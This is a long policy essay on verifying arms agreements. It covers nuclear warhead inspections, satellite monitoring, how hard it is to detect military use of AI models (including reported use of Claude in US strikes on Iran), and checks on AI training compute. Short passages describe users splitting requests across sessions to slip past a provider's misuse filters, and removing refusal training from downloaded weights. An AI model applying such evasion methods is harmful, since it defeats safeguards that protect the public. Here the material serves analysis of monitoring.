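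No government wants a rival to see its warhead designs, which could help the rival build better weapons or find ways to disable the warheads. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 also forbids nuclear-armed states from helping other countries acquire nuclear weapons, so they cannot show a design to inspectors from a non-nuclear state.

The INF Treaty limited what inspection equipment could record. At the Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk, American inspectors used an X-ray machine to check that departing canisters did not contain SS-20s. The memorandum restricted the image to a strip covering the second stage, 69.5 centimetres to either side of the missile's centre line. The Soviet side placed radiation sensors along the railway wagon to check that the beam stayed within the strip, and could shield everything else. If the image was too wide, the inspectors had to erase it while their hosts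 watched, and start again. At Menzingen, the measuring equipment likewise gave minimal output and stored no gamma-ray spectra or other data, according to *Neutron and Gamma Measurements During a Verification Exercise in Switzerland* (2023).

### Devices that report only yes or no

A more general solution is to let a machine take the full measurement but show the inspectors only a pass-or-fail result. Engineers call this an information barrier. In August 2000, American scientists demonstrated one to Russian officials at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. Red or green lights showed whether an object had agreed properties, such as containing more than a set amount of plutonium. Britain and Norway later built a prototype together. No treaty has included any of these machines.

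The difficulty is getting both sides to trust the machine. If the inspectors supply it, the host may suspect that it secretly stores the data. If the host supplies it, the inspectors may suspect that someone has rigged it to show green. Each side can examine the hardware and software, but modern electronics have many places to hide something.

Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a way round this in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). In cryptography, a zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Their test compares the object with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine, perhaps one the inspectors picked at random from a deployed missile.

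Out of the inspectors' sight, the host puts each object between a source of high-energy neutrons and a bank of detectors. The detectors contain droplets that turn into bubbles when neutrons hit them, so there are no electronics to tamper with. Some parts of a warhead stop more neutrons than others, so the bubbles would form a shadow picture of its design. To prevent this, the host secretly preloads the detectors with the negative of that picture.

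If a genuine warhead would add 1,000 bubbles to one detector and 3,000 to another, the host preloads the first with 4,000 and the second with 2,000, so that both finish at 5,000. Because a genuine warhead produces the same total in every detector, the inspectors learn only that it matches. If a fake adds 1,500 bubbles to the first detector, the total there is 5,500. The excess of 500 is about seven times the typical random variation, which is √5,000, or about 71. The host also gives the preloaded counts the same random variation that a real count would have, so small differences between totals reveal nothing.

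A dishonest host could load the detectors so that a fake would pass. The host therefore has to prepare two sets, and the inspectors randomly assign one to the reference warhead and the other to the object under test. A set prepared for the fake has a 50% chance of ending up behind the real warhead, where it produces an uneven image. The host would escape detection half the time in one round, but only about once in a thousand times over ten rounds.

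The 2014 paper tested the idea with computer simulations. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues then showed in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) that the equipment could tell different arrangements of aluminium and steel cubes apart. This is encouraging for the physics, but it does not settle how the two sides would agree on a reference warhead or how the method would work in a military bunker.

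These tests matter most for a disarmament treaty, where a state might hand over dummies for dismantling and keep the real warheads. Morić and Korda point out that a state otherwise gains little by declaring a warhead nuclear when it isn't. A government that wants to show that its gliders are conventional needs only a neutron count, a much simpler test that has been part of treaty inspections since the 1980s.

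### After the inspectors leave

The neutron count shows only what a missile contained at the time of the inspection. If the missile has interchangeable warheads, a crew could swap them later that day. For Dark Eagle, the result might be good enough for years, because the United States would probably need to design and test a nuclear version before deploying one.

China's DF-26 is the usual example of a missile with interchangeable nuclear and conventional warheads. According to The Washington Times, a US Defense Intelligence Agency report includes a photograph of the missile with a hinged door through which crews could load either kind, a feature the report calls "unique among China's nuclear capable systems". The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists doubts that the swap is so simple. Published descriptions tend to call it quick without giving a time, and other operations offer only a rough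 guide. Morić and Korda cite an estimate of about 12 hours to load a Russian SS-18 into its silo, but that means moving an entire heavy missile. Under New START, a base had an hour after an inspection was announced before it had to stop movements, and Russia was often able to drive mobile launchers out in that time. A treaty would probably have to assume that a trained crew with a replacement warhead at hand could make the swap within hours.

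Random inspections would still be useful in peacetime. If a state secretly kept nuclear warheads on a tenth of its declared conventional missiles, and inspectors checked 18 of those missiles at random each year, the chance of missing every nuclear one would be 0.9^18, or about 15%. Inspectors would therefore probably discover the deception within a year, but they would have no such chance against a state that changed its warheads only when a crisis began.

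Inspectors could seal the payload door and check at the next visit whether anyone had opened it. Under New START, they could already seal the exits of a room while escorts moved an object out of their sight, to make sure that nobody brought in a substitute. But with an ordinary seal, they wouldn't learn of a break until they returned. An electronic seal could alert them sooner, but armies hide mobile missiles to protect them and would hardly accept a transmitter on the launcher. Crews might also need to open the door for maintenance.

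Storing the warheads somewhere else would help more, because re-arming would then involve a journey that others might notice. China may already do this. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists thinks President Xi's purge of military leaders, including those of the missile force, makes it unlikely that the military holds nuclear warheads in normal times. China also seems to separate its nuclear missile units from its non-nuclear ones. The Bulletin's *Chinese land-based missile brigades, 2026* (2026) lists a DF-26 brigade at Qingyang, in the east of the country, as having a nuclear role, but not a brigade at Shangrao that has the DF-15B and may be changing to the DF-17. If Beijing agreed, inspectors could visit a base like Shangrao and confirm that it stored no nuclear warheads, much as the Swiss exercise assumed.

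These arrangements may not last. Acton wrote in 2020 that pressure within China to stop separating the brigades might be growing, and the Pentagon expects China to keep many of its warheads at higher readiness by 2030. Russia says it stores its shorter-range nuclear weapons centrally, apart from their launchers, but outsiders cannot check this, and many regional stores are close to missile garrisons. NATO has this problem in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the Baltic, where it has to guess which warheads are available to the missiles and aircraft.

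Warning of re-arming also carries a risk. A government that saw its enemy taking nuclear warheads out of storage during a crisis would be alarmed and might do the same. But it would at least be reacting to a real change, whereas a government that cannot tell the warheads apart may react when nothing has changed.

### Monitoring without inspectors

Russia has refused on-site inspections since 2022. In November 2025, three months before New START expired, Igor Morić, a physicist at Princeton University, and Matt Korda, of the Federation of American Scientists, published a report proposing a way to do without them. They want the United States and Russia to keep to the treaty's limits, exchange data again and use satellites to check the declarations with the inspected side's help, a method they call "cooperative technical means". They cite SALT II, an unratified 1979 treaty that the two governments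 observed until 1986 without on-site inspections.

Under the plan, one side would choose a missile and a time, and the other would open the silo or uncover the missile's front section while a satellite passed overhead. Mobile launchers and bombers would carry codes large enough to read from space. Satellites could then count launchers and re-entry vehicles, and the inspected side could be sure that the other side learned only what a camera can record from a few hundred kilometres away.

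The plan also covers warheads in storage. This part would still need people, because inspectors would make some initial visits to sites declared free of nuclear weapons. After that, radar satellites would monitor for movement. By comparing two radar images of the same place, analysts can detect vehicle tracks and other slight changes to the ground, even through cloud or at night. Morić and Korda suggest covering access roads with compacted sand or laying metal chains across them, which a lorry would disturb. Concrete blocks in front of the bunker doors would force the owner to bring in heavy equipment before removing any weapons, giving satellites more time to detect the activity.

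The plan would work fairly well for detecting a large build-up, but it could not show what a re-entry vehicle contains. Morić and Korda accept that it would be impossible to tell a nuclear one from a decoy without on-site visits. A satellite image that President Trump posted in 2019 revealed that American spy satellites can distinguish details of 10 centimetres or less, but even cameras that sharp could not tell a nuclear glider from a conventional one with the same outer shell. Visible differences can also be very small. The American B-52 bombers that can carry nuclear weapons have a fin on each side of the fuselage that is about 30 centimetres long, the length of one pixel in a good commercial satellite image.

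Satellites could also miss small movements. They have occasionally photographed convoys carrying nuclear weapons, but they do not watch any site continuously. Morić and Korda reasonably argue that cheating on a scale large enough to upset the nuclear balance would be hard to hide. But far fewer weapons could cause confusion over a conventional missile, since a Dark Eagle battery has at most eight missiles. If a crew changed the warhead on one DF-26 inside a garage, using a warhead already at the base, a satellite would have nothing to record.

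## What makes an AI training run or deployment military, and would it show?

Changing the warhead on a DF-26 takes a spare warhead and probably a few hours. Moving an AI model from civilian to military work may take only a new contract or a different question from a user. A missile becomes nuclear only when its crew fits a nuclear warhead, but a military purpose can enter an AI system at six points: the training data, the main training run, fine-tuning (later, smaller training for a particular task), the connection to tools and sensors, the contract, or a single use.

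How much shows at each point depends on who is looking. An outsider here means a foreign government with satellites, news reports and spies. A cloud provider rents out computing in its data centres and may also run the model for its customers. An inspector would have the right to enter the data centre and read the files, though no international agreement gives anyone that right today.

| Where the purpose enters | Outsider | Cloud provider | Inspector |
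|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Almost nothing | How much data the customer stores, and the contents if the customer has not encrypted them | The data and their labels |
| Main training run | A large building that uses a lot of power | Which customer is using how many chips, and for how long | The code, the data and the finished weights |
| Fine-tuning | Nothing | A small job among thousands | The examples, if the owner declares the job |
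| Tools and sensors | The drone or missile, if there is one | Connections that pass through its own network | What the model receives and what it can control |
| Contract | The customer's name, if somebody announces it | Its own customer, who may be a reseller | The terms |
| Single use | Perhaps the result, such as an air strike | Requests and answers, if it runs the model and keeps records | Logs, if the user kept them |

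The last column is optimistic, because it assumes that the host declares every job and keeps honest records.

### One model, three uses

Suppose a company trains a general model on web pages, books and code. The main run uses 10,000 chips for 90 days and takes 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP. One customer then offers the finished model to the public as a chatbot, another uses it to plan deliveries, and an army uses it to help choose targets.

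| | Public chatbot | Logistics planner | Targeting aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main run | 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP on general data | The same run | The same run |
| Fine-tuning | Conversations that people have rated | Stock and delivery records | Old intelligence reports with the targets marked |
| Tools and sensors | Web search | Warehouse database, road maps | Drone and satellite images, military maps |
| Customer | Anyone | A supermarket, or an army | An army |

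All three columns share one main run, which may have happened before any customer had signed anything. Neither a satellite watching the building for all 90 days nor an inspector inside it would therefore have found anything that pointed to one use over another. The company could have run exactly the same computation even if it had privately planned from the start to sell to the army.

Fine-tuning is where the three start to differ, and it is small. If the army's engineers use 64 of the same chips, at 10^15 operations a second each, for three days (about 259,000 seconds), they perform

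64 × 10^15 × 2.59 × 10^5 ≈ 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP.

The fine-tuning uses about one part in 4,700 of the computing in the main run. A monitor who could measure the company's total computing to within 1% would have a margin of error 47 times larger than the fine-tuning job. The army might also skip the fine-tuning, because a capable general model can summarise an intelligence report from a written instruction alone.

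Military use is also hard to detect in daily traffic. Suppose the public chatbot answers 500 million questions a day, while the targeting staff ask 100 questions about each of 1,000 targets. The army's 100,000 questions equal 0.02% of the chatbot's traffic. Even if each took ten times as much computing as a chatbot question, they would add only 0.2% to the computing load. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) accept in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a study of how states could check rules on large-scale computing, that small deployments could go undetected within the margins of error of power meters and similar sensors.

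Even an inspector who can see everything about the logistics planner may not be able to tell whether it is military. Software that assigns pallets to lorries works much the same for tinned food and for ammunition, and a supply corps needs both.

### Data that gives the purpose away

The purpose of some training runs is clear from their data, which nobody would collect for another reason. A model trained on thousands of underwater recordings, each labelled with a class of submarine, is almost certainly for a navy. Radar tracks of missiles in flight are nearly as clear a sign of military purpose. Unlabelled underwater recordings would be weaker evidence, since marine biologists also use underwater microphones to follow whales. The labels are decisive because they specify what the model is meant to recognise.

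Export-control officials can already restrict software "specially designed or modified" for a weapon, and SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, has examined how that test applies to AI. Basic learning algorithms rarely meet it, because people use them for many purposes. Training data are more likely to meet it, because developers select and label them to suit what they want the model to do. Many arms makers also build their own data sets, which makes the purpose easier to establish. The test does not work for general models sold off the shelf, and SIPRI concludes that controlling all of them would seriously disrupt ordinary trade.

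*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, describes a small group of freelancers, probably based in Russia, who were building a swarm of attack drones. They trained a model to recognise objects in combat footage from Ukraine and sorted the objects into "enemy" and "friendly". The military purpose would have been obvious to anyone who opened the data set. But the group trained its model on rented hardware, at a scale far too small for a monitor of giant data centres to notice.

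Military training runs are hard for a verifier to identify because those that use data revealing their purpose are mostly small. Large runs are easy to notice, but they use general data. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could restrict military models by limiting the use of weapons data, but add that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military tasks.

If a developer mixed data that reveals a military purpose into a large training run, sampling might catch it. If one document in a thousand came from a navy's sonar archive, an inspector who read 5,000 documents at random would miss all of them less than 1% of the time (0.999^5,000 ≈ 0.7%). At one document in 100,000, the inspector would miss them 95% of the time. Baker and colleagues similarly say their methods could check a rule covering 90% of a model's training data, but not necessarily one covering all of it. But a careful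 navy would keep its sonar archive out of the main run and add it during fine-tuning, on its own computers.

Both specialised and general-purpose AI are now used in and around nuclear forces. In a survey of official, technical and press sources, *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, Saalman (2026) reports that China has used AI to improve the guidance and manoeuvring of the DF-26 and of hypersonic glide vehicles. A model that steers a glider needs data about gliders, so its purpose would be obvious to anyone who saw the data. Saalman also lists the use of OpenAI's models at US national laboratories, under the heading of managing and securing the nuclear stockpile. The main training run behind a general model, such as those in ChatGPT, would not show that a weapons laboratory was going to use it.

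### Hickey's dilemma

*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey 2024), which Alan Hickey wrote while working at OpenAI, is an early and fairly complete statement of this problem. Hickey argues that states will want general models throughout their economies because the models make people more productive, and that the same models will strengthen their armed forces. A rival that sees the investment therefore can't tell how threatened it should feel, and may assume the worst.

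Hickey built on two ideas from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Distinguishability is how easily others can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. Integration is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the economy, and so how much an inspection of it would reveal. Vaynman and Volpe argue that a technology with low distinguishability and high integration is the hardest to monitor. If distinguishability also covers telling nuclear weapons from conventional ones, a glider has low distinguishability. But only armed forces use gliders, and an inspector who counts neutrons at the nose to check for a nuclear warhead learns very little else. General AI models have low distinguishability and high integration. An inspector who read a navy's fine-tuning data to establish its purpose would also learn which submarines that navy can hear.

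He then rated the stages of development by how well they separate the two uses:

| What others could examine | Distinguishability | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Very low | Companies keep the details secret, and a model's weights fit in a fairly small file |
| Data | Low | The bulk of it is general, though fine-tuning data reveal more |
| Compute | Low to medium | Large runs use visible amounts of power, but the chips have many civilian uses |
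| Software | Medium | It depends on who the user is |
| Military hardware | High | The type of equipment, its tests and its location all give evidence |

An example from missile defence illustrates the high rating for hardware. In 2009, by Hickey's account, Vladimir Putin supported an American plan to place the Aegis defence system in the Black Sea because the system would not work very well against Russian missiles. Its narrow abilities made it believable that the Americans were worried about Iran. Hickey expects general software to weaken such signals, since a model that can predict the path of a medium-range missile may also be able to predict the path of a longer-range one, though the interceptor would still lack the range.

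In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre (2023) compared AI to electricity and thought a complete ban on its military use unworkable, but suggested that states could regulate visible features of AI-enabled weapons, such as size, weight and payload. This would limit the weapons without anyone having to examine the AI, but it would not limit a targeting aid, which has no physical features to measure.

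Parts of Hickey's paper are out of date. He expected military systems to run mostly on older chips, and he noted that the models then in military use were usually small and specialised. He also described a conversion rate between civilian and military progress, y/x, where military capabilities improve by y percent as a result of an x percent improvement in civilian models. A rate close to 1 means that the two kinds of progress have become hard to tell apart. In 2024 he judged the rate to be low because the models were too unreliable for most military work. Nobody has measured it since, but within two years the American armed forces were using a commercial general-purpose model in a war.

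### Claude in Maven

On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The United States attacked Iran the next day, and its forces used Anthropic's model Claude in the attack. US Central Command used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios", according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026). Olson points out that the same model could help a reader draft a marketing email. Soldiers were still using Claude on 4 March, according to Semafor's *US military is using Claude in Iran amid Anthropic feud* (2026).

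Outsiders know of the Pentagon's use of Claude through anonymous sources and officials' remarks, which give few details. A Reuters report reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Iran* (2026) confirmed through a source that the Pentagon had used Claude in the attack on Iran, but Reuters could not determine how. The Soufan Center's *AI Integration in Operation Epic Fury and Cascading Effects* (2026) judged that analysts had probably reached Claude through Palantir's platforms, which combine intelligence streams and let users question a language model. Claude's place in Maven is well established, because a senior Pentagon official later described moving Maven to other models, but its contribution to any particular strike is not.

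One strike on the first day hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg in June that he did not know what role Claude had played (Stan 2026, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*). He added that this kind of use did not violate the company's policies, because a human makes the final decision. American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the platform, so they may have used the model in many small ways, any of which might or might not have mattered. It is not publicly known whether Claude contributed to the Minab strike.

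Amodei's answer matters for verification because the developer is better placed than any foreign government to know how its model is used. Anthropic knew how it had trained the model and who the customer was, but it still could not say what the model had done on a given day, probably because the work took place inside a classified military system.

### What a contract can show

The dispute behind Trump's order was over the terms of use. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of American citizens and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon replied that it must be able to use the software for "all lawful purposes" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*), and then named the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting on 25 September (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s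 blacklisting of Anthropic*).

Claude would have been a military product under either version of the contract. It was already helping to plan air strikes under a developer that wanted limits, and the argument was about which military uses to forbid. The wording would still have mattered to foreign readers. They could have held the parties to a ban on autonomous weapons, although they would have had no way to check compliance. "All lawful purposes" rules out almost nothing that an outsider might worry about.

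A contract's original purpose may not last either. In 2025 the Pentagon hired several AI companies to provide chatbots for office work, and its ambitions have since widened to command decisions, according to *The Charge of the Silicon Brigade* (Getto, 2026), an opinion piece that calls for an auditable record of every military use. An observer who read the early announcements would have classed these deals as administrative.

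Maven remained a military system after its AI model was replaced. By 10 September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work off Anthropic's models, Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters. Maven had switched months earlier, and its users now had xAI's Grok and newer versions of ChatGPT. In October Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said the replacement had caused no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Both men had reasons to make the change sound painless, and it took most of a year to complete across the department. But if they are even roughly right, the model is the interchangeable part of the system. Much as crews may be able to change the payload on a DF-26 missile, the Pentagon changed the general model inside Maven and kept the targeting system.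 An inspector looking for the military component would therefore have to examine the data feeds, the maps and the people using them.

### What a provider can read

An individual use of a model leaves more evidence when the developer runs the model and an ordinary account holder sends the requests. Anthropic's investigators described six cases of work on conventional weapons, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The Yemeni group was working on guided rockets and on a family of missiles that included a version with a hypersonic glide vehicle. It used Claude in place of human software engineers. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours its members asked Claude why the test had failed.

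These users knew they might be monitored. They hid what the software was for and split the work into separate sessions so that no single session revealed the programme. Anthropic's filters blocked many of their requests but not all. In another case, a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to write price enquiries and tender documents for goods with both civilian and military uses. Anthropic called such activity particularly hard to identify because the requests "seem individually mundane". Investigators could recognise the purpose only by reading many requests together. The drone builders held nine accounts and had used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work.

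A provider can therefore detect military work that governments and UN panels used to piece together from recovered wreckage, though nobody knows how many groups Anthropic missed. The method also relies on the provider being able to read the traffic. Some business customers pay for a service that keeps no record of their requests, and one research platform in Anthropic's report used such a service to hide its contents. Private subscriptions are another problem. One US official told Vincent that 20 minutes at home with a private Claude subscription achieved as much as four hours on government systems. An official who did government work that way would look to the company like any other subscriber.

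### Models anyone can download

None of these checks applies to a model that users run on their own computers. Many developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. A military user who downloads a model can skip the large training run, which in the example above took 10,000 chips for 90 days, and start with the fine-tuning, which took 64 chips for three days.

A trained model is easy to move. One with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and can be sent over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in about 13 minutes. The large training run that produced it may have taken place in another country, at a company that had no military customers and did not know who would use the model. A state that monitored such a run perfectly would correctly classify it as civilian, even if a military later used the model.

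Downloading a model also removes the developer's safeguards. Hickey points out that a user who holds the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. The developer also can't cut the user off by closing an account, because a downloaded model runs without one. A Chinese defence researcher described in Anthropic's report was building software to plan attacks on air defences, and ran a second model on an internal network alongside Claude. Anthropic could ban the researcher's accounts but had no control over the second model.

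A state could try to detect military AI by finding the computers that run it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on devices that would enforce rules on AI chips, suggests that governments may often be content to rely on their intelligence services to locate military computing sites, but warns that some dangerous uses may not need a site that is easy to find. It also raises the possibility, which it calls speculative, that a chip might detect that it was operating a military drone and lock itself. That might work for a drone with distinctive controls, but summarising reports for a targeting officer would involve the same arithmetic as summarising them for an insurer.

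### A payload to measure

Inspectors could tell the Soviet SS-20 missile from the SS-25 by measuring neutrons. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, use this example in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. They note that trained experts can independently confirm such physical measurements, and that AI has no equivalent. Researchers are learning to interpret how models work internally, but their methods do not yet give answers that all experts would accept.

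Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to lead in filling this gap. They call for agreements on which weights, code, training data and logs inspectors may see, and for research on computing limits that would apply only to military AI. They expect such limits to meet less resistance than limits on everyone. They also suspect that military systems that use more computing tend to be riskier, which they present as a hypothesis to test. The drone group's small model is a reason to doubt it, at least for weapons that choose their own targets.

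A limit on military computing alone also requires someone to decide which computing is military. Fujimoto and Benz define military AI as systems that a state's military institutions develop, operate or use. This sensible definition would work for a data centre that an army owns and declares. But it depends on the user, so a general model could become military AI as soon as an army started using it, even if the model hadn't changed. A government could avoid the limit by leaving the large training run to a civilian company and fine-tuning the resulting model later.

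Inspectors could also test what a model can do, which is the closest equivalent to weighing a missile's payload. Hickey recommends such evaluations, including new ones for military tasks. They would help show how dangerous a model could be, but a general model that planned a military campaign well might plan a product launch equally well, and inspectors could not tell from a high score which use its owner intended.

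A model fine-tuned on labelled sonar recordings has something like a payload, because an inspector could play it a recording of a submarine and see whether it named the class. A general model may have none. If the army in the example used its copy without fine-tuning, an inspector who compared its weights with those of the public chatbot's model would find them identical.

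## What can be verified about AI computing without knowing its purpose?

An inspector who cannot tell what a model is for could still learn how much computing its training took, where the chips are and whether their owner declared the work. A purpose-neutral limit is a cap or reporting duty that applies whatever a weapon carries or a computation is for. New START's cap on the warheads carried by missiles was one example. For AI, it might be a cap on the FLOP in any single training run, or a duty to report every run above a certain size.

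Such a limit would apply to civilian and military AI alike, so it would restrict the large civilian models that the army in the earlier example could fine-tune for targeting, and nobody would have to establish who would use them.

Baker and colleagues chose to track computing because large-scale AI, by which they mean thousands of chips running for months, needs specialised hardware in quantities that are hard to conceal. Electricity is a worse indicator because it has too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up so little space that an owner can easily hide them.

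### Four ways to cheat and six ways to catch it

In the system that Baker and colleagues describe, companies and governments would first declare the large groups of chips they own and what they use them for. A state could then cheat in four ways. It could lie about the work a declared data centre did, report the work honestly and hope that nobody noticed it broke a rule, run unreported work on declared chips, or hide a whole data centre. Verifiers have to guard against all four, because a cheat would choose whichever was most likely to work.

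Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks. Three use technology: security features inside the chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and intelligence agencies. Each full layer could in principle cover all four kinds of cheating. If each layer had a 50% chance of catching a violation and the layers failed independently, three layers would miss one violation in eight and six would miss one in 64. Real layers would probably be less independent, since a government that can frighten its engineers into silence may also be able to tamper with its chips.

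Verification methods that rely on people need no new technology. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest offering whistleblowers asylum and a way to report that works even under intense state surveillance. They judge that governments could set up such a programme, and a right to interview AI staff, within a year. It is unclear how well this would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

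### Finding the data centres

Satellites and public records already reveal the largest AI sites. Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a big site needs cooling equipment that is visible from above. Researchers often measure sites in H100-equivalents, after an NVIDIA chip that performs about 10^15 operations a second. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examined how visible sites of different sizes would be. The table compares its findings with the time each site would need for two sizes of training run, if its chips worked at 40% of full speed.

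| Chips (H100-equivalents) | Power | What an observer could notice | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 megawatts | A site that is difficult to conceal even on purpose | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling equipment too large for the building | 3 days | 290 days |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Cooling like that of a hospital or hotel | 29 days | 8 years |
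| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Nothing distinctive, since the chips fit in a 12-metre container | 290 days | 79 years |

Data centres are much harder to detect below 10 megawatts. The researcher Joshua Clymer wrote a program that recognises them in satellite images. It found every site above that size in its sample and missed every site below it. Small sites are also hard to identify from electricity records. A 10-megawatt site uses power day and night, but so do paper mills, smelters and cryptocurrency mines, and a 0.1-megawatt site's electricity use resembles that of millions of ordinary businesses.

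Those findings assume that nobody is hiding anything. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a state could hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if it tried, though they thought this would be difficult at the upper end of that range.

Sales records supply some of the missing information. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, had located sites holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips and had traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further tracing to leave about a million chips with no known owner. A tenth of those chips in one place would be enough for the 29-day run in the table.

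Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking the chips instead of searching for buildings. Very few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all of the advanced ones, three firms make the special memory they need, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print their finest circuits. Inspectors could record each new chip at the factory and follow it to its data centre. They would also need access to China's growing chip industry, and chips already sold would remain a problem.

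### Counting chips and declaring the work

Counting hardware at a declared site is fairly simple. Inspectors can check serial numbers against a list and install cameras to show whether anyone adds or removes hardware. Many data centres already have security cameras, so the main change would be to let foreign inspectors view the footage or install their own cameras.

A chip could also help show where it is by answering signals from servers in known places. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most about 500 kilometres from the server. The chip would sign its reply with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

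The most detailed scheme of declarations is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which includes a full draft treaty. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to stop the development of AI far more capable than people until they know how to make it safe. Within 120 days, each government would have to move every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s into declared sites and list the chips' locations and serial numbers. It would have to update the list every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would still count until inspectors had seen them destroyed.

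Under the draft, a developer planning a training run above 10^22 FLOP would also have to show inspectors all the code and data beforehand and estimate the total compute. During the run, it would keep what Scher and Thiergart call a training transcript, which contains everything somebody else would need to repeat the computation, including the data, the settings and regular saved copies of the weights (checkpoints).

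Governments have already required much simpler declarations. A 2023 American executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations but did not provide for inspections. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

### Accounting for chip-time

A truthful declaration of one job does not show that the chips did nothing else. According to Scher and Thiergart, the owner can rule out a large run by showing either that the chips could not have taken part in one or that they were busy with something else. If the time left unaccounted for is too short for a forbidden run, the inspectors don't have to know exactly what the chips did during it.

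Suppose that a data centre has 100,000 chips, each able to perform 10^15 operations a second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume that they reach 40% of that speed. (The MIRI draft uses 50%, which it describes as realistic but optimistic.) The whole site then performs

10^5 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP a second,

and it reaches 10^26 FLOP in 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days. An inspector who knew only the number of chips would have to assume that the owner could complete such a run every month.

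Suppose the owner can account for 95% of the chip-time. The shares are invented, but Scher and Thiergart describe the checks.

| Share of chip-time | What the owner declares | How inspectors could check |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | Training a model within the limit | Repeat a sample of the work |
| 35% | Answering users' questions | Confirm that the links between groups of chips are too slow for large training runs |
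| 15% | Switched off | Read the power meter |
| 5% | No explanation | None |

The unexplained 5% is 2 × 10^18 FLOP a second. At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take 5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 580 days. Inspectors who had watched the site for a year could therefore conclude that it had not completed a secret run of that size.

A careful inspector would change two of the assumptions behind this conclusion. If the hidden work ran at the chips' full speed instead of 40% of it, the run would take about 230 days. Developers are also learning to train one model across several sites. Even at 40% speed, ten such data centres, each with 5% of its time unexplained, could together reach 10^26 FLOP in 58 days. The accounts therefore have to cover all of a country's large sites together.

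The declared work is also hard to measure exactly. Chips often repeat calculations during training, because this can be more efficient than storing the results. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run declared at 10^25 FLOP for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. An owner might exaggerate this repetition to hide other work on the chips, so inspectors would need a good estimate of how much computing the declared work should require.

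### Repeating a sample of the work

Inspectors can test a training transcript by rerunning a few randomly chosen stretches of the training. If they start from one checkpoint and use the same data and settings, they should arrive at the next checkpoint, apart from tiny differences that arise because chips do not always round numbers in the same way.

If a developer invented 100 of the 1,000 stretches in a transcript, inspectors who repeated 30 chosen at random would have about a 4% chance of missing all the false ones. The check would use 3% of the original compute, so 3,000 similar chips could examine the 29-day run in 29 days.

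Smaller lies take more checking to catch. If only 10 of the 1,000 stretches were false, inspectors who repeated 30 would miss them all about 74% of the time. They would have to repeat about 260, more than a quarter of the run, to bring that down to 5%. Even 1% of a 10^26 FLOP run is 10^24 FLOP, the size above which MIRI's draft would ban any training run.

To re-run the work, inspectors need the developer's weights, code and data, which no company would willingly give to a foreign government. Scher and Thiergart therefore want the checks done on a cluster that both sides have examined and guard together. The cluster would take in the developer's files and release only a short verdict, much like the information barriers built for inspecting nuclear warheads. Researchers have tested forms of re-running on small models, but no rival governments have built such a cluster. Scher and Thiergart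 estimated that re-running would take one to five years to develop.

Cryptography could in principle replace the trusted cluster. A developer could produce a zero-knowledge proof that a declared computation gave the declared result, without revealing the weights. But by one estimate, producing the proof takes about 500,000 times as much computing as the original job. The example's 100,000 chips would need about 40,000 years to prove the whole run of 10^26 FLOP, and nearly seven years to prove even the army's three-day fine-tuning job of 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP. Full proofs are therefore impractical for large training runs unless the overhead falls enormously.

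### Limiting the links between groups of chips

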